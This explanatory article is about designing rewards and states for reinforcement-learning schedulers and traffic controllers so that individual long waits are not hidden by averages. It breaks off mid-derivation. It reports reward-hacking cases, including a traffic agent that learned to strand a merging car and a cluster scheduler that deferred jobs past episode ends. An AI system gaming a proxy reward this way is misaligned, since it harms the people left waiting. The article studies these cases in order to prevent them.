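# Hidden waiting costs in reinforcement learning, and how to design rewards and states that show them

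## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program (the agent) by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many rounds shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total. Researchers have trained such agents to set traffic lights and to decide which job a computing cluster runs next. In both tasks, the agent decides who waits. The score usually measures waiting as a queue length or an average delay, so one person can wait indefinitely while the score stays good. That person's long wait doesn't affect the agent's decisions unless a designer deliberately makes it count.

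### One driver on the side road

Ten drivers are queuing on the main road at a junction. Time moves in equal steps. At each step one driver joins the queue and, if the light is green, one leaves, so the queue stays at 10 while the light is green. Another driver waits on the side road. Serving that driver takes three steps: the agent changes the lights, lets the driver go, and changes the lights back. During those steps three drivers join the main-road queue and none leave, so it grows to 13. Arrivals and departures then balance again, and the queue stays at 13.

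(The example is hard on purpose. The main road runs exactly at capacity and never works off the three extra drivers. With a little slack it would, and serving the side road would cost far less.)

Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every person still waiting at the end of each step. If it never serves the side road, the penalty is 11 at every step, or 1,100 over 100 steps. If it serves the side-road driver immediately, the penalty is 12 at each of the first two steps and 13 at each of the remaining 98, or 1,298 in total. Leaving the driver waiting therefore gives a lower total penalty. This is still true at step 50 and at step 5,000, because the driver's 5,000th step of waiting adds the same penalty as the first.

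Each choice to keep the main road moving is a *deferral*: a decision to serve someone else now and leave a given person waiting. Deferral is ordinary, and no queue works without it. *Starvation* is deferral of the same person without end, or far beyond any acceptable wait. (A "person" here is anyone or anything that waits for service, so a caller, a patient or a computing job counts as much as a driver.)

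Starvation at the junction would be easy to miss. The main road flows, every driver who joins it gets through after 10 steps, and one car sits at a red light on the side road. Checking the average wait would not expose the problem either, because the average is lower when that car is never served. Over 100 steps, 111 people use the junction. Their average wait within that time is about 9.9 steps if the agent never serves the side road, including the one driver's wait of 100 steps, and 11.7 if it serves that driver at once.

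*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) introduced Decima, an agent trained to schedule jobs on a computing cluster. Decima developed a similar problem when training runs ended at a time it could predict. It learned to put off certain large jobs until after the end, when they no longer lowered its reward. In continuous operation, where runs had no end, some jobs then waited indefinitely.

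Long waits at traffic lights can also harm people other than the driver who waits, because drivers often regard a very long red light as unfair and some run it, causing accidents. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) gives this as one reason to care about fairness in signal control, a subject it describes as largely overlooked. Researchers who measure starvation have to choose a threshold. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) measures it as the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any one approach to a junction stays above 60 seconds. This would detect the lone driver's wait on the side road, but because it also relies on an average, it could miss the same wait in a lane where most other drivers get through quickly.

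### The terms, at the junction

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the signal controller is the agent. The controller observes the traffic, chooses an action such as extending or changing a green phase, and receives a reward based on delay, throughput or queue length. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the standard vocabulary at length.

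A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. "Keep the main road green" and "serve the side road once somebody there has waited 20 steps" are both policies, but an agent can follow the second only if it can tell how long somebody has waited.

The *per-step reward* is the number the agent receives after each step. A cost is simply a negative reward, so 11 people waiting means a reward of −11. The *return* is the sum of these rewards, and it is the return that training pushes up. Usually the sum is discounted:

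G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a charge of 11 that falls ten steps later counts for about 3.8 (11 × 0.9¹⁰). Murphy's two reasons for discounting are that it keeps the total finite when the task never ends and that it favours results that come soon. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that everything stops at the next step. At γ = 0.99, an endless run of 11s adds up to 1,100, the same as 100 steps of 11 without discounting.

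The *state* is everything that determines what happens next, and the *observation* is the part of it that the agent receives. The observation can leave out how long someone has waited. A sensor under the side road, for example, may register that a car is there but not when it arrived, so the agent receives the same observation whether the driver has waited 2 steps or 200. Murphy calls this kind of confusion, in which different situations produce the same observation, perceptual aliasing.

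The last term is the *Markov property*. A state has this property if it alone, without the history, determines the probabilities of the next state and reward. At the junction with a charge of 1 per waiting person, the number of drivers on each road and the current position of the lights are enough to work out the next numbers and the next charge, so a state made of those facts has the Markov property. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for real signal controllers. It argues that if traffic arrives uniformly, the vehicle count on each lane and the signal phase fully describe how the junction evolves. The paper's agent receives only the counts and the phase.

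But suppose that a driver who has waited 60 steps runs the red light, or that the designer adds a penalty for any wait over 60 steps. The counts then lose the Markov property, because two junctions with identical counts can have different futures if the driver at one has just arrived and the driver at the other has waited almost 60 steps. Adding the driver's *elapsed wait* (w), the number of steps waited so far, to the state restores the property. Murphy notes that, in principle, a state can always be made Markov by including enough of the past.

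### Counting people and counting waits

A charge of 1 per waiting person at each step penalizes both crowding and waiting time. Without discounting, the total charge equals the total number of steps people spend waiting. For example, suppose drivers A, B and C arrive at a traffic light in steps 1, 2 and 3. They leave in the order they came, during steps 4, 5 and 8. Each 1 in the table marks a driver still waiting at the end of a step.

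| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | | 3 |
| Driver B | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | 3 |
| Driver C | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| People present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Adding along the bottom row gives the agent's total charge: 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11. Adding down the last column gives everyone's waits: 3 + 3 + 5 = 11. The totals have to agree, since both count the same 1s. In symbols, let e(i, t) be 1 if person i is waiting at the end of step t and 0 otherwise. Then

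Σₜ (people present at t) = Σₜ Σᵢ e(i, t) = Σᵢ Σₜ e(i, t) = Σᵢ (wait of person i).

In queueing theory, the averaged form of this relation is called Little's law, L = λW, where L is the average number of people present, λ is the rate at which they arrive, and W is their average wait. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that the law holds because each customer in line adds to both the number of people present and the total time spent waiting. On the main road, one driver arrives per step, so with 10 drivers present each waits 10 steps, and with 13 present each waits 13.

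Little also proves that the law is exact over any finite period, even one that begins or ends with people in the queue, as long as we count only the waiting done inside the period. The side-road driver therefore adds 100 to the total for the first 100 steps, however long that driver waits afterwards.

Many designers choose the count because of this identity. *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepRM, an agent that schedules jobs on a cluster. To shorten average completion time, Mao and colleagues propose a per-step reward of minus the number of unfinished jobs. Decima makes decisions at irregular intervals, so its reward multiplies the number of jobs present by the time since the last decision. Zheng and colleagues penalize their signal controller for the total queue length, and show that with γ = 1 a lower average queue means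 a lower average travel time.

In simulations built from recorded traffic, vehicles at the first of four Los Angeles junctions took 42 seconds on average under the controller of Zheng and colleagues. They took 90 seconds under an earlier learned controller with a more elaborate reward, and 350 under fixed-time lights. Zheng and colleagues reported no traffic measure other than average travel time, so we can't tell how long the unluckiest driver waited.

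The sum cannot settle that, because Little's proof assumes nothing about the order of service. If the lights in the three-driver example serve the latest arrival first, with departures at the same moments as before, C waits 1 step, B waits 3, and A waits 7. The total is still 11. The number of people present at the end of each step is also the same, so the agent receives the same seven charges. No learning algorithm could use those charges to prefer one order to the other.

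### The two places where a wait can be recorded

A designer can include a person's waiting time in the reward, the state, or both. Including it in only one generally fails.

If the elapsed wait is added only to the reward, the agent's penalty grows the longer the side-road driver waits, but its observation still contains only the counts and the lights. Situations that look identical to the agent can then carry different penalties. Without memory, it can at best learn one response to all of them, such as switching the lights at random now and then. It will interrupt the main road as readily for a driver who has just arrived as for one who has waited 200 steps.

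A mismatch of this kind does not always prevent good performance. DeepRM's reward covers every job in the system, while its state describes only the first ten waiting jobs and counts the rest. Mao and colleagues point out that the reward therefore depends on information missing from the state, but they still report good results. However, they aimed for a good average, and the ten jobs described were always the earliest to arrive.

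The opposite arrangement, with elapsed waits in the state and a flat penalty of 1 per person, fails for a simpler reason. Even if the state shows that the driver has waited 500 steps, the agent still compares 11 with 13, because the penalty doesn't depend on how long each person has waited. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues added the average waiting time to their agent's state and kept the queue-length reward. Average travel time rose from about 32 seconds to 39. That is a fair argument for leaving waits out of the state when only the average matters. It has little bearing on a designer who also wants to prevent starvation, because the reward gave the agent no incentive to act on an individual's wait.

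So the reward has to give the agent a reason to end a long wait, and the state has to let the agent tell when a wait has become long. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about fairness in *Remembering to Be Fair*. They compare two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. One ships 20,000 a month to the first country for two months, then 20,000 a month to the second for two months. The other ships 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first plan the second country waits two months for its shipments to start. They argue that whether a process is fair depends on its history, so a fair policy needs some memory of that history. Their examples include waiting times for hospital admission and surgery.

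### The order of the decisions

It makes sense to settle the reward before the state, because the reward determines what the agent needs to know. The designer first decides whose waiting the reward counts. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), a traffic agent trained to keep average speed high learned to stop a merging car permanently. The designer then chooses when the reward penalizes a wait and how fast the penalty grows. A convex penalty, which adds more for each step than for the one before, can make one very long wait outweigh many short ones. The discount factor and the length of the training runs determine how much of a distant wait still counts.

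The designer can then check whether the agent can tell how long someone has waited. If it can't, the designer can add elapsed waits to the state, while keeping the state small enough to learn from. The reward needs a separate penalty for people who give up and leave, because otherwise a shorter queue looks like good service. People who disappear from the record while still waiting must also stay in the count. Some limits, such as a maximum wait, may be too important to trade off against other rewards, so the designer fixes them in advance. Finally, the designer tests the system and checks for individual long waits, which a good average can hide.

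## Check whose waiting the reward counts

The designer first lists everyone the agent can keep waiting. At a junction, that means the drivers on each approach, including any queuing beyond the sensors' range, and the pedestrians at the crossings. For each person, the designer then asks how much the reward falls if that person waits one more step and nothing else changes.

For a reward that charges people while they wait, the answer is a weight. With e(i, t) again 1 while person i waits and 0 otherwise, the reward is

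r(t) = −Σᵢ c(i) e(i, t),

where c(i) is the cost of one step of person i's waiting. In the side-road example every c(i) was 1. Other rewards contain weights that nobody chose on purpose, and some of those weights are zero.

Rewards often leave out the time pedestrians spend waiting. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020) points out that most reinforcement learning work on traffic signals covers only vehicles, although the great majority of real urban junctions have pedestrians. If the reward omits pedestrians, the agent can hold them at the kerb all day without penalty. A reward can also miss waiting that happens where nobody measures it. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways, because monitoring every road costs too much, and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

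### The car that never merged

In Pan and colleagues' highway experiment, the stopped car did count towards the reward, but not by enough. They simulated a highway with an on-ramp. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they could and slowing down when they got too close to the car in front. The agent controlled the acceleration of the remaining cars. For each of these, it received the car's position and speed and those of the cars directly ahead and behind, but not how long any car had been standing.

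The true objective was to keep commutes short and acceleration low. For training, Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with the cars' mean velocity, which sounds like another way to measure congestion. They trained policies of many sizes in this and three other environments, including a simulated pandemic and a video game. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

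Smaller policies let the ramp cars merge, which slowed the highway slightly, while larger policies stopped them on the ramp. Stopping them raised mean velocity because the highway cars, which far outnumbered the ramp cars, no longer had to slow down for merging traffic. It also raised mean commute time because the people in the stopped cars were stuck on the ramp. The behavior changed suddenly as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues gave 23 of these policies a clear label and judged 7 of those 23 problematic. The policy they chose as a trusted reference had a single hidden layer of four units.

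A small network is still not a safe choice, because stopping the car earned more reward all along and the small policies had not learned to do it. A designer who tests a small agent and then deploys a larger one could miss the problem.

Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 30 m/s and one car stands on the ramp. The average speed is (20 × 30 + 0) / 21 = 28.6 m/s. If the car merges and all 21 cars then travel at 28 m/s, the average falls to 28 m/s. Keeping the car stopped therefore gives a higher average at every step, however long it has waited.

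This comparison assumes that merging slows the highway for good. Suppose instead that everyone slows to 28 m/s for ten steps and then returns to 30. Merging lowers the average speed by 0.57 m/s at each of the ten slow steps, then raises it by 1.43 m/s at every later step, so it makes up the loss within four more steps. A second stopped car would bring the average without merging down to 27.3 m/s, and merging would score higher. With 100 cars on the highway, though, the agent could leave seven cars stopped and still score higher by not merging. The reward therefore depends on how many cars are stopped, but not on how long any of them has waited.

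A stopped car lowers the average speed by the normal speed divided by the number of cars present, so one stranded driver counts less on a busier road. The drop is 30/21, or 1.43 m/s, in the example, but only 0.30 m/s on a road with 101 cars.

Total delay would not be a better measure in this example. Each second, the stopped car loses one second, while 21 cars travelling at 28 m/s instead of 30 m/s lose a total of 1.4 seconds, so stopping the one car still causes less delay. The two measures can disagree when the number of cars on the road changes, because adding cars reduces each stopped car's effect on the average but not on the total.

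In the full simulation, speed was a poor proxy for total commute time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, repeated the experiment and scored the results by total commute time. Agents trained on speed alone had a median score of −57,380, about 25 times worse than the −2,280 scored by cars that followed a model of human driving. Agents trained on the true objective scored −930.

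Laidlaw and colleagues also show why speed looks like a sensible reward. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic data contain almost no cases where higher speeds don't go with shorter commutes. Their remedy penalizes the agent for reaching situations that the human-driver model rarely reaches. The best version scored −1,150. The penalty helps only if the reference behaviour is itself acceptable. If the existing controller already strands someone, an agent that stays close to it will probably do the same.

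Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, study the same traffic problem. Their training reward combines speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The true reward has the same weights but uses commute time instead of speed. They train the agent to do well under the worst-case reward among those correlated with the training reward to a chosen degree. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it outputs the weights under which the policy does worst, so a designer can see where the policy is vulnerable. That version lost some of its advantage when the test reward included features missing from its list, and reweighting can't protect people whose waiting isn't measured by any feature on the list.

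A more direct solution is to add a penalty for the stranded car. *Z-Merge* (2025), a study of cars that learn to merge, penalizes queues both on the main road and in the acceleration lane. It also adds a deadlock penalty that grows as a merging car nears the end of its lane, to stop cars from getting stuck there. However, this deadlock penalty depends on the car's position rather than how long it has waited.

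### Long jobs and the slowdown reward

A reward can also count everyone but give some people very little weight. A well-known example from computer scheduling is *slowdown*, the total time a job spends in the system divided by its running time. A job that waits w steps and then runs for T steps has a slowdown of (w + T) / T. To turn this into a per-step reward, the designer subtracts 1/T for each job at every step until it finishes. Over the job's w + T steps in the system, these penalties add up to its slowdown.

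*On the impact of MDP design for Reinforcement Learning agents* (Cunha and Chaimowicz, 2021) works through a small example. Three jobs of 2, 3 and 4 steps arrive together at a cluster with two processors, and each needs one processor. If the two shorter jobs start first, the 4-step job waits 2 steps. The slowdowns are 1, 1 and 1.5, an average of 1.17. If the two longer jobs start first, the 2-step job waits 3 steps and has a slowdown of 2.5, which raises the average to 1.5.

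The preference for short jobs becomes extreme when running times differ widely. The penalty for an hour of waiting is 1 for a one-hour job and 0.01 for a 100-hour job. If one of each is waiting for the same machine, running the short job first delays the long one by an hour, for a penalty of 0.01. Running the long job first delays the short one by 100 hours, for a penalty of 100. The reward therefore favours the short job by 10,000 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 if every waiting job carried the same hourly penalty. If another one-hour job arrives before the first has finished, the agent faces the same choice with the same penalties. The agent can pass over the long job every hour for months, and schedulers have kept computing jobs waiting for as long as 170 days.

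There is a reasonable case for these weights, because an hour's delay matters little to someone whose job will run for four days and a lot to someone who expected a result by lunchtime. But the weights stay the same however long a job waits. A 100-hour job that waits 100 days adds 24 to the total penalty, the same as a one-hour job that waits one day, though few people would knowingly treat those waits as equally bad.

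Li, Lan and Papka (2024), in *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, checked what an agent learns from this reward. They trained a scheduler on records from a real supercomputer, then fitted a decision tree to imitate its choices. The tree relied mainly on the running time each user had requested and tended to choose short jobs. They then added the time each job had already waited to both the reward and the agent's inputs. The new tree relied mainly on waiting time and chose jobs in nearly the order they arrived.

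Average waits and slowdowns were up to 66% lower with the original slowdown reward. Li and colleagues conclude that past waiting should be left out of both the reward and the input when the aim is a low average slowdown, and their results support this. But they report only averages, which show how much running jobs in nearly the order of arrival increased average waits and slowdowns, but not how much it helped the longest-waiting jobs. The scheduler also chose only among the 20 jobs at the front of the queue. That rule favours older jobs whatever the reward, so it may have prevented some of the starvation that the slowdown reward would allow.

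A window like this can cause trouble if the reward counts only the jobs inside it. Cunha and Chaimowicz tested a reward that penalized the agent only for the ten jobs it could currently choose from, reasoning that it can't act on the others. Jobs further back added no penalty while they waited. The researchers combined this change with a more compact state and fewer decision points. The combination significantly lowered average slowdown in five of the ten scenarios they compared, and significantly raised it in one.

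Even so, the reward could give the agent a reason to leave the window blocked. Ten 100-hour jobs in the window would bring a total penalty of 0.1 per step, however many jobs were waiting behind them. Starting one of the ten might let a one-hour job move into the window, which would add a penalty of 1 per step. The simulations ran for 100 steps with no job longer than 48, which left little room for a long blockage.

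### Speed rewards at real junctions

A speed reward can still work well, as Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) found for a junction in Greater Manchester in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*. They built a simulation of the junction from three and a half months of sensor data and trained agents on a range of rewards. Each agent chose between green for the main road and green for the side roads, and could extend either one indefinitely.

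Rewards based on speed gave the lowest average waits overall. The best version multiplied average speed by an estimate of demand, which partly offsets the dilution on busy roads. Under this reward, drivers waited an average of 6.1 seconds at low demand, 8.2 at medium and 14.3 at high. Penalizing stopped time gave 6.6, 11.9 and 26.3 seconds, even though waiting time was the measure of success. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that speed works better because it depends only on the present moment and also penalizes cars creeping forward, which a queue count leaves out.

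The merge arithmetic helps explain why the speed reward didn't fail here. The side roads at this junction carry significant traffic, so if an agent never served them, many cars would soon be stopped and the average speed would drop sharply. The reward wouldn't protect a lone driver on a quiet side road in this way. It didn't protect pedestrians either, because the study left them out and removed the signal stage that serves them.

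In *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Koohy, Stein and colleagues got very different results with simulated traffic from Ingolstadt, Germany. They compared eleven rewards with MOVA, a control system widely used in Britain. Each junction had its own agent, so one agent's decisions changed the traffic that reached the next junction. The table compares some of their average waits with those from Manchester.

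| Reward or controller | Greater Manchester, one junction, high demand | Ingolstadt, several junctions, normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 15.0 s | 1,282 s |
| Queue length | 16.2 s | 67 s |
| Total waiting time | 26.3 s | 34 s |
| Conventional controller | 27.9 s | 163 s |

The order of the three rewards is reversed. Koohy and colleagues suspect that agents had trouble distinguishing low speeds they caused themselves from those caused by a signal upstream, but they did not test this. The studies also summarize training differently. The Manchester figures come from the best of ten training runs for each reward, while the Ingolstadt figures are averages over 20 runs, including any bad ones.

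When Koohy and colleagues increased the Ingolstadt traffic by half, the best reward multiplied the queue length by the longest current wait. It gave an average wait of 118 seconds, against 320 for queue length alone. They believe a reward based only on queues favours the busiest direction and leaves some cross-traffic waiting for a long time. That would be the side-road problem again, but they report averages for whole runs, which can't confirm it.

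Changing the weights can also change the result within a single study. Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, trained agents to reduce carbon dioxide emissions at a simulated junction. A speed reward worked well and a queue reward less well. A reward for less braking failed on its own, perhaps because a car held at a red light doesn't brake. Yet an equal mix of the queue and braking rewards gave the lowest emissions. A mix of the queue and speed rewards worked well only when the queue weight was close to zero.

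### What an average can hide

Even the best average in these comparisons could hide a very long wait for one driver. At high demand, 2,400 cars an hour reach the Manchester junction, or 1,200 in a half-hour run. One driver stuck for the full 1,800 seconds would add only 1.5 seconds to the average. The average under the best speed reward was 1.9 seconds lower than under the queue reward, so it could include one such driver and still be lower.

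An average of 14.3 seconds across 1,200 cars comes to about 17,200 seconds of waiting. That is enough for nine drivers to wait the entire half hour, if nobody else waited. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but neither the average nor the margins of error that Cabrejas Egea and colleagues give can rule it out. The margins describe how much the average varied between runs, rather than how much waits varied between drivers.

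## Choose when the waiting cost is charged

After deciding whose waiting counts, the designer has to choose when the reward penalizes it. The reward can include a penalty at every step while a person waits, or one penalty for the whole wait when the agent serves them. A third option, common in traffic research, is to reward the agent for any fall in the total accumulated wait of the people present. These options give the agent very different incentives to end a wait, even though all three seem to penalize waiting.

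### The same wait under three charges

If a person waits w steps and then leaves, a *running charge* penalizes the agent by 1 at each of those steps. A *charge at service* applies the whole penalty of w at the step when the person leaves.

The *difference reward* is W(t) − W(t+1), where W(t) is the sum of the elapsed waits of everyone present at time t. Each waiting person adds 1 to W per step, which lowers the agent's reward by 1. When a person who has waited w steps leaves, their wait is removed from W, which raises the reward for that step by w.

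Discounted to the moment the person arrives, the costs are:

- running charge: 1 + γ + … + γ^(w−1) = (1 − γ^w) / (1 − γ)
- charge at service: wγ^w
- difference reward: (1 − γ^w) / (1 − γ) − wγ^w

The difference reward's cost is therefore the running charge minus the charge at service.

| Charge | Discount factor | Waits 10 steps | Waits 60 steps | Waits for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running charge | 1 | 10 | 60 | no limit |
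| Charge at service | 1 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | no limit |
| Running charge | 0.99 | 9.6 | 45.3 | 100 |
| Charge at service | 0.99 | 9.0 | 32.8 | 0 |
| Difference reward | 0.99 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 100 |

Charging at service assigns the lowest cost to the person who waits forever. The difference reward charges for that person, because the refund never comes, but charges little or nothing for anyone who eventually leaves. Only the running charge assigns a substantial cost to all three waits.

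Lift controllers often receive a penalty for waiting at every step. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a lift problem in which the agent loses 1 point at each step for every person in a queue or in the car. The stated goal is to minimize the waiting time of all *transported* passengers. Read literally, that excludes anyone the lift never picks up, but the penalty at each step still includes them.

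The controller in *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) loses 0.01 points per waiting passenger at each small step of the simulation, and gains 2 points when a passenger boards and 2 more when one gets out. If no lift ever collects a passenger, the controller misses those 4 points, which equal the penalty for one passenger waiting 400 steps. The bonuses therefore act as a fixed penalty for never serving someone, on top of the penalty for waiting.

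A running charge gives the agent a reason to end a wait, but the agent still has to learn how. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) describes a simulated hospital department that scans children's hearts. The agent loses 4 points per minute for each waiting patient who came on time and 2 for each who came late. Early in training, it still left rooms and staff idle while a suitable patient waited. The designers added a penalty of 10 points per minute for each idle pair of room and sonographer, but only while a suitable patient is waiting.

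### Why a charge at service rewards delay

Suppose someone has waited w steps. Serving them now costs w. Serving them one step later costs w + 1, but discounting multiplies that by γ. Delay is cheaper when

γ(w + 1) < w, that is, when w > γ / (1 − γ).

The threshold is 9 steps at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99, and 999 at γ = 0.999. Past the threshold, each further step of delay lowers the cost, so the agent has the most reason to leave waiting the people who have already waited longest.

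A high threshold offers less protection than it seems to, because the agent can compare serving now with serving much later. If someone has already waited w steps, serving them k steps from now costs γ^k(w + k). With w = 10 and γ = 0.99, serving now costs 10, serving in 100 steps costs about 40, serving in 360 steps costs 9.9, and serving in 1,000 steps costs 0.04. Never serving costs nothing, so an agent that plans far enough ahead minimizes its cost by never serving anyone who has already waited.

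Squaring the charge might look like a remedy, since it makes long waits far more expensive. It only moves the threshold, from 99 steps to about 199. In general, if the charge is the wait raised to some power p, a delay of k steps costs γ^k(w + k)^p. One more step of delay multiplies this by

γ × ((w + k + 1) / (w + k))^p.

As k grows, the fraction approaches 1, and so does its pth power. The multiplier therefore approaches γ, which is less than 1, so the cost shrinks towards zero for any p.

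To offset discounting, the charge would have to grow by a factor of about 1/γ per step of waiting. For instance, a charge of (γ^(−w) − 1) / (1 − γ) exactly equals the running charge after discounting. But after a wait of 1,000 steps, it is about 2.3 million in a single step, and someone who is never served still incurs no charge.

Turning discounting off removes the gain from a short delay, because each further step then adds 1 to the penalty. The agent still receives no penalty for people it never serves. If the training run has an end, the agent can also postpone serving people until after it, as Decima did with its large jobs.

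Some designs reward the agent for serving people instead of penalizing it for making them wait. *Deep reinforcement learning for the dynamic vehicle dispatching problem* (2023) rewards the agent for assigning a vehicle to a request. The reward is the estimated length of the ride plus a constant, discounted over the time from assignment to arrival. Here, discounting favours prompt service because a later reward is worth less. However, an agent that ignores a request loses at most the reward for that one ride.

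The same limit applies to throughput, which gives a reward of 1 for each car that clears the junction. At γ = 0.99, holding a car for 60 steps reduces the discounted reward for that car by 0.45, and holding it forever reduces it by 1. In the Greater Manchester comparison by Cabrejas Egea and colleagues, throughput was the worst reward at every level of demand. Cars waited an average of 28.0 seconds at low demand and 55.7 at high demand with the throughput reward, compared with 6.6 and 16.2 with the queue-length reward.

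A penalty at the end of an episode can account for people who never get served. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (2026), requests that robots can still serve incur no penalty while they wait, because holding one back may save capacity for a better use. Any request still unassigned at the end incurs a large penalty. This works when the end is near enough that discounting doesn't shrink the penalty too much. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 that is 500 steps away counts for only 6.6.

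### Hospital targets that counted patients at treatment

People respond to a charge at service in much the same way. Patients in England have a right to start non-urgent, consultant-led treatment within 18 weeks of referral. NHS England (2015) explained in a board paper that it measured this in three ways. Hospitals had to treat 90% of patients who needed admission, and 95% of those who didn't, within 18 weeks. Of the patients not yet treated, 92% had to have waited less than 18 weeks.

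The first two standards measured a patient's wait only when treatment began. Once a patient had waited more than 18 weeks, treating them counted against the hospital, but leaving them on the list did not. In an official letter in June 2015, *Making waiting time standards work for patients*, the service's national medical director, Bruce Keogh, wrote that a hospital would "effectively receive a black mark" for treating such a patient.

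Under the 90% standard, a hospital had to treat nine patients in time to offset each one it treated late. In a House of Lords debate that November, a speaker described this ratio and said there was "no doubt" that hospitals were managing their lists on that basis (Parallel Parliament, 2015).

The third standard, introduced in 2012, counts everyone still waiting at the end of each month, so treating a late patient improves the figure. Keogh reported that the number waiting over 18 weeks fell by almost 100,000 in the year after its announcement, and that hospitals treated record numbers of long-waiting patients when the health service temporarily suspended the other two standards. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed, but both results are what we would expect from the incentive.

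Keogh recommended dropping the two standards that counted patients when they were treated, and the health service accepted. NHS England's *Consultation on National Variation to change RTT sanctions* (2015) then proposed removing the fines attached to those standards and doubling the fine under the remaining one, from £150 to £300 for each patient over the permitted number at the end of a month. That fine works like a running charge, because a patient still on the list can be counted again the next month.

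### The difference reward in SUMO-RL

A designer who trains a traffic agent may get the difference reward without choosing it, because it is the default in SUMO-RL, a toolkit that connects the traffic simulator SUMO to learning agents. SUMO-RL's *Reward* page defines the default as the change in the total delay of all approaching vehicles. Hugging Face's *SUMO-RL Environment* documents a version with the same default for OpenEnv, another framework for training agents, and describes a positive reward as a sign that waiting time has decreased.

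That is true of the total, but the total also falls whenever someone leaves, however long they waited. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, give the formula in full. Their W adds up the waits of the vehicles on the roads leading to the junction, so a vehicle's wait disappears from it once the vehicle has crossed. (SUMO has its own rules for measuring each wait.)

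For example, the three drivers from earlier wait 3, 3 and 5 steps if they go in order of arrival, or 7, 3 and 1 if the latest arrival goes first.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, first come first served | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | |
| Reward | −1 | −2 | −3 | +1 | +2 | −1 | −1 | +5 | 0 |
| W, latest arrival first | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 | |
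| Reward | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 | +7 | 0 |

Both sums are zero, and they would be zero for any other waits too. Without discounting, every intermediate total appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the sum *telescopes*:

(W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + … + (W_(T−1) − W_T) = W₀ − W_T.

Only the starting and final totals remain. If the road is empty at the start and end of the run, the agent earns the same return whatever it does in between.

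If people are still waiting at the end, the agent has a reason to clear them just before the run stops. In a run of 100 steps, never serving the side-road driver leaves a final total of 155 steps of waiting, with 100 from that driver and 55 from ten main-road drivers who have waited 1 to 10 steps each. Serving the side-road driver early leaves 91, from the 13 drivers then on the main road. Serving the side-road driver in the last two steps leaves 78, because the main-road queue has time to reach only 12, so the best plan is to keep the side-road driver waiting for 99 steps.

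### What discounting changes

When γ is below 1, the refund is worth less than the charges because it comes later, so part of the charge for each wait remains. A standard result on *reward shaping* (adding extra rewards to speed up learning) shows how large that part is.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains the 1999 result that adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to each reward, where Φ is a function of the state, doesn't change the best policy. This holds in an endless discounted run for any bounded Φ. Over T steps, the discounted additions telescope to γ^TΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). The first term fades to zero as T grows, and no policy can change the second.

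Now let Φ be −W. The added term is then W(t) − γW(t+1). The difference reward has no γ in that place, so it splits into two parts:

W(t) − W(t+1) = [W(t) − γW(t+1)] − (1 − γ)W(t+1).

The part in brackets has no effect on which policy is best. If someone waits forever, W grows without bound, but only linearly with time, and γ^T shrinks faster than W grows. The remaining term charges, at each step, 1 − γ for every step of waiting that the people present have accumulated. At γ = 0.99, a driver who has waited 10 steps adds a charge of 0.1 per step, and one who has waited 100 steps adds 1 per step.

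Over a wait of w steps, ignoring discounting between the steps, these charges add up to

(1 − γ)(1 + 2 + … + w) = (1 − γ)w(w + 1) / 2,

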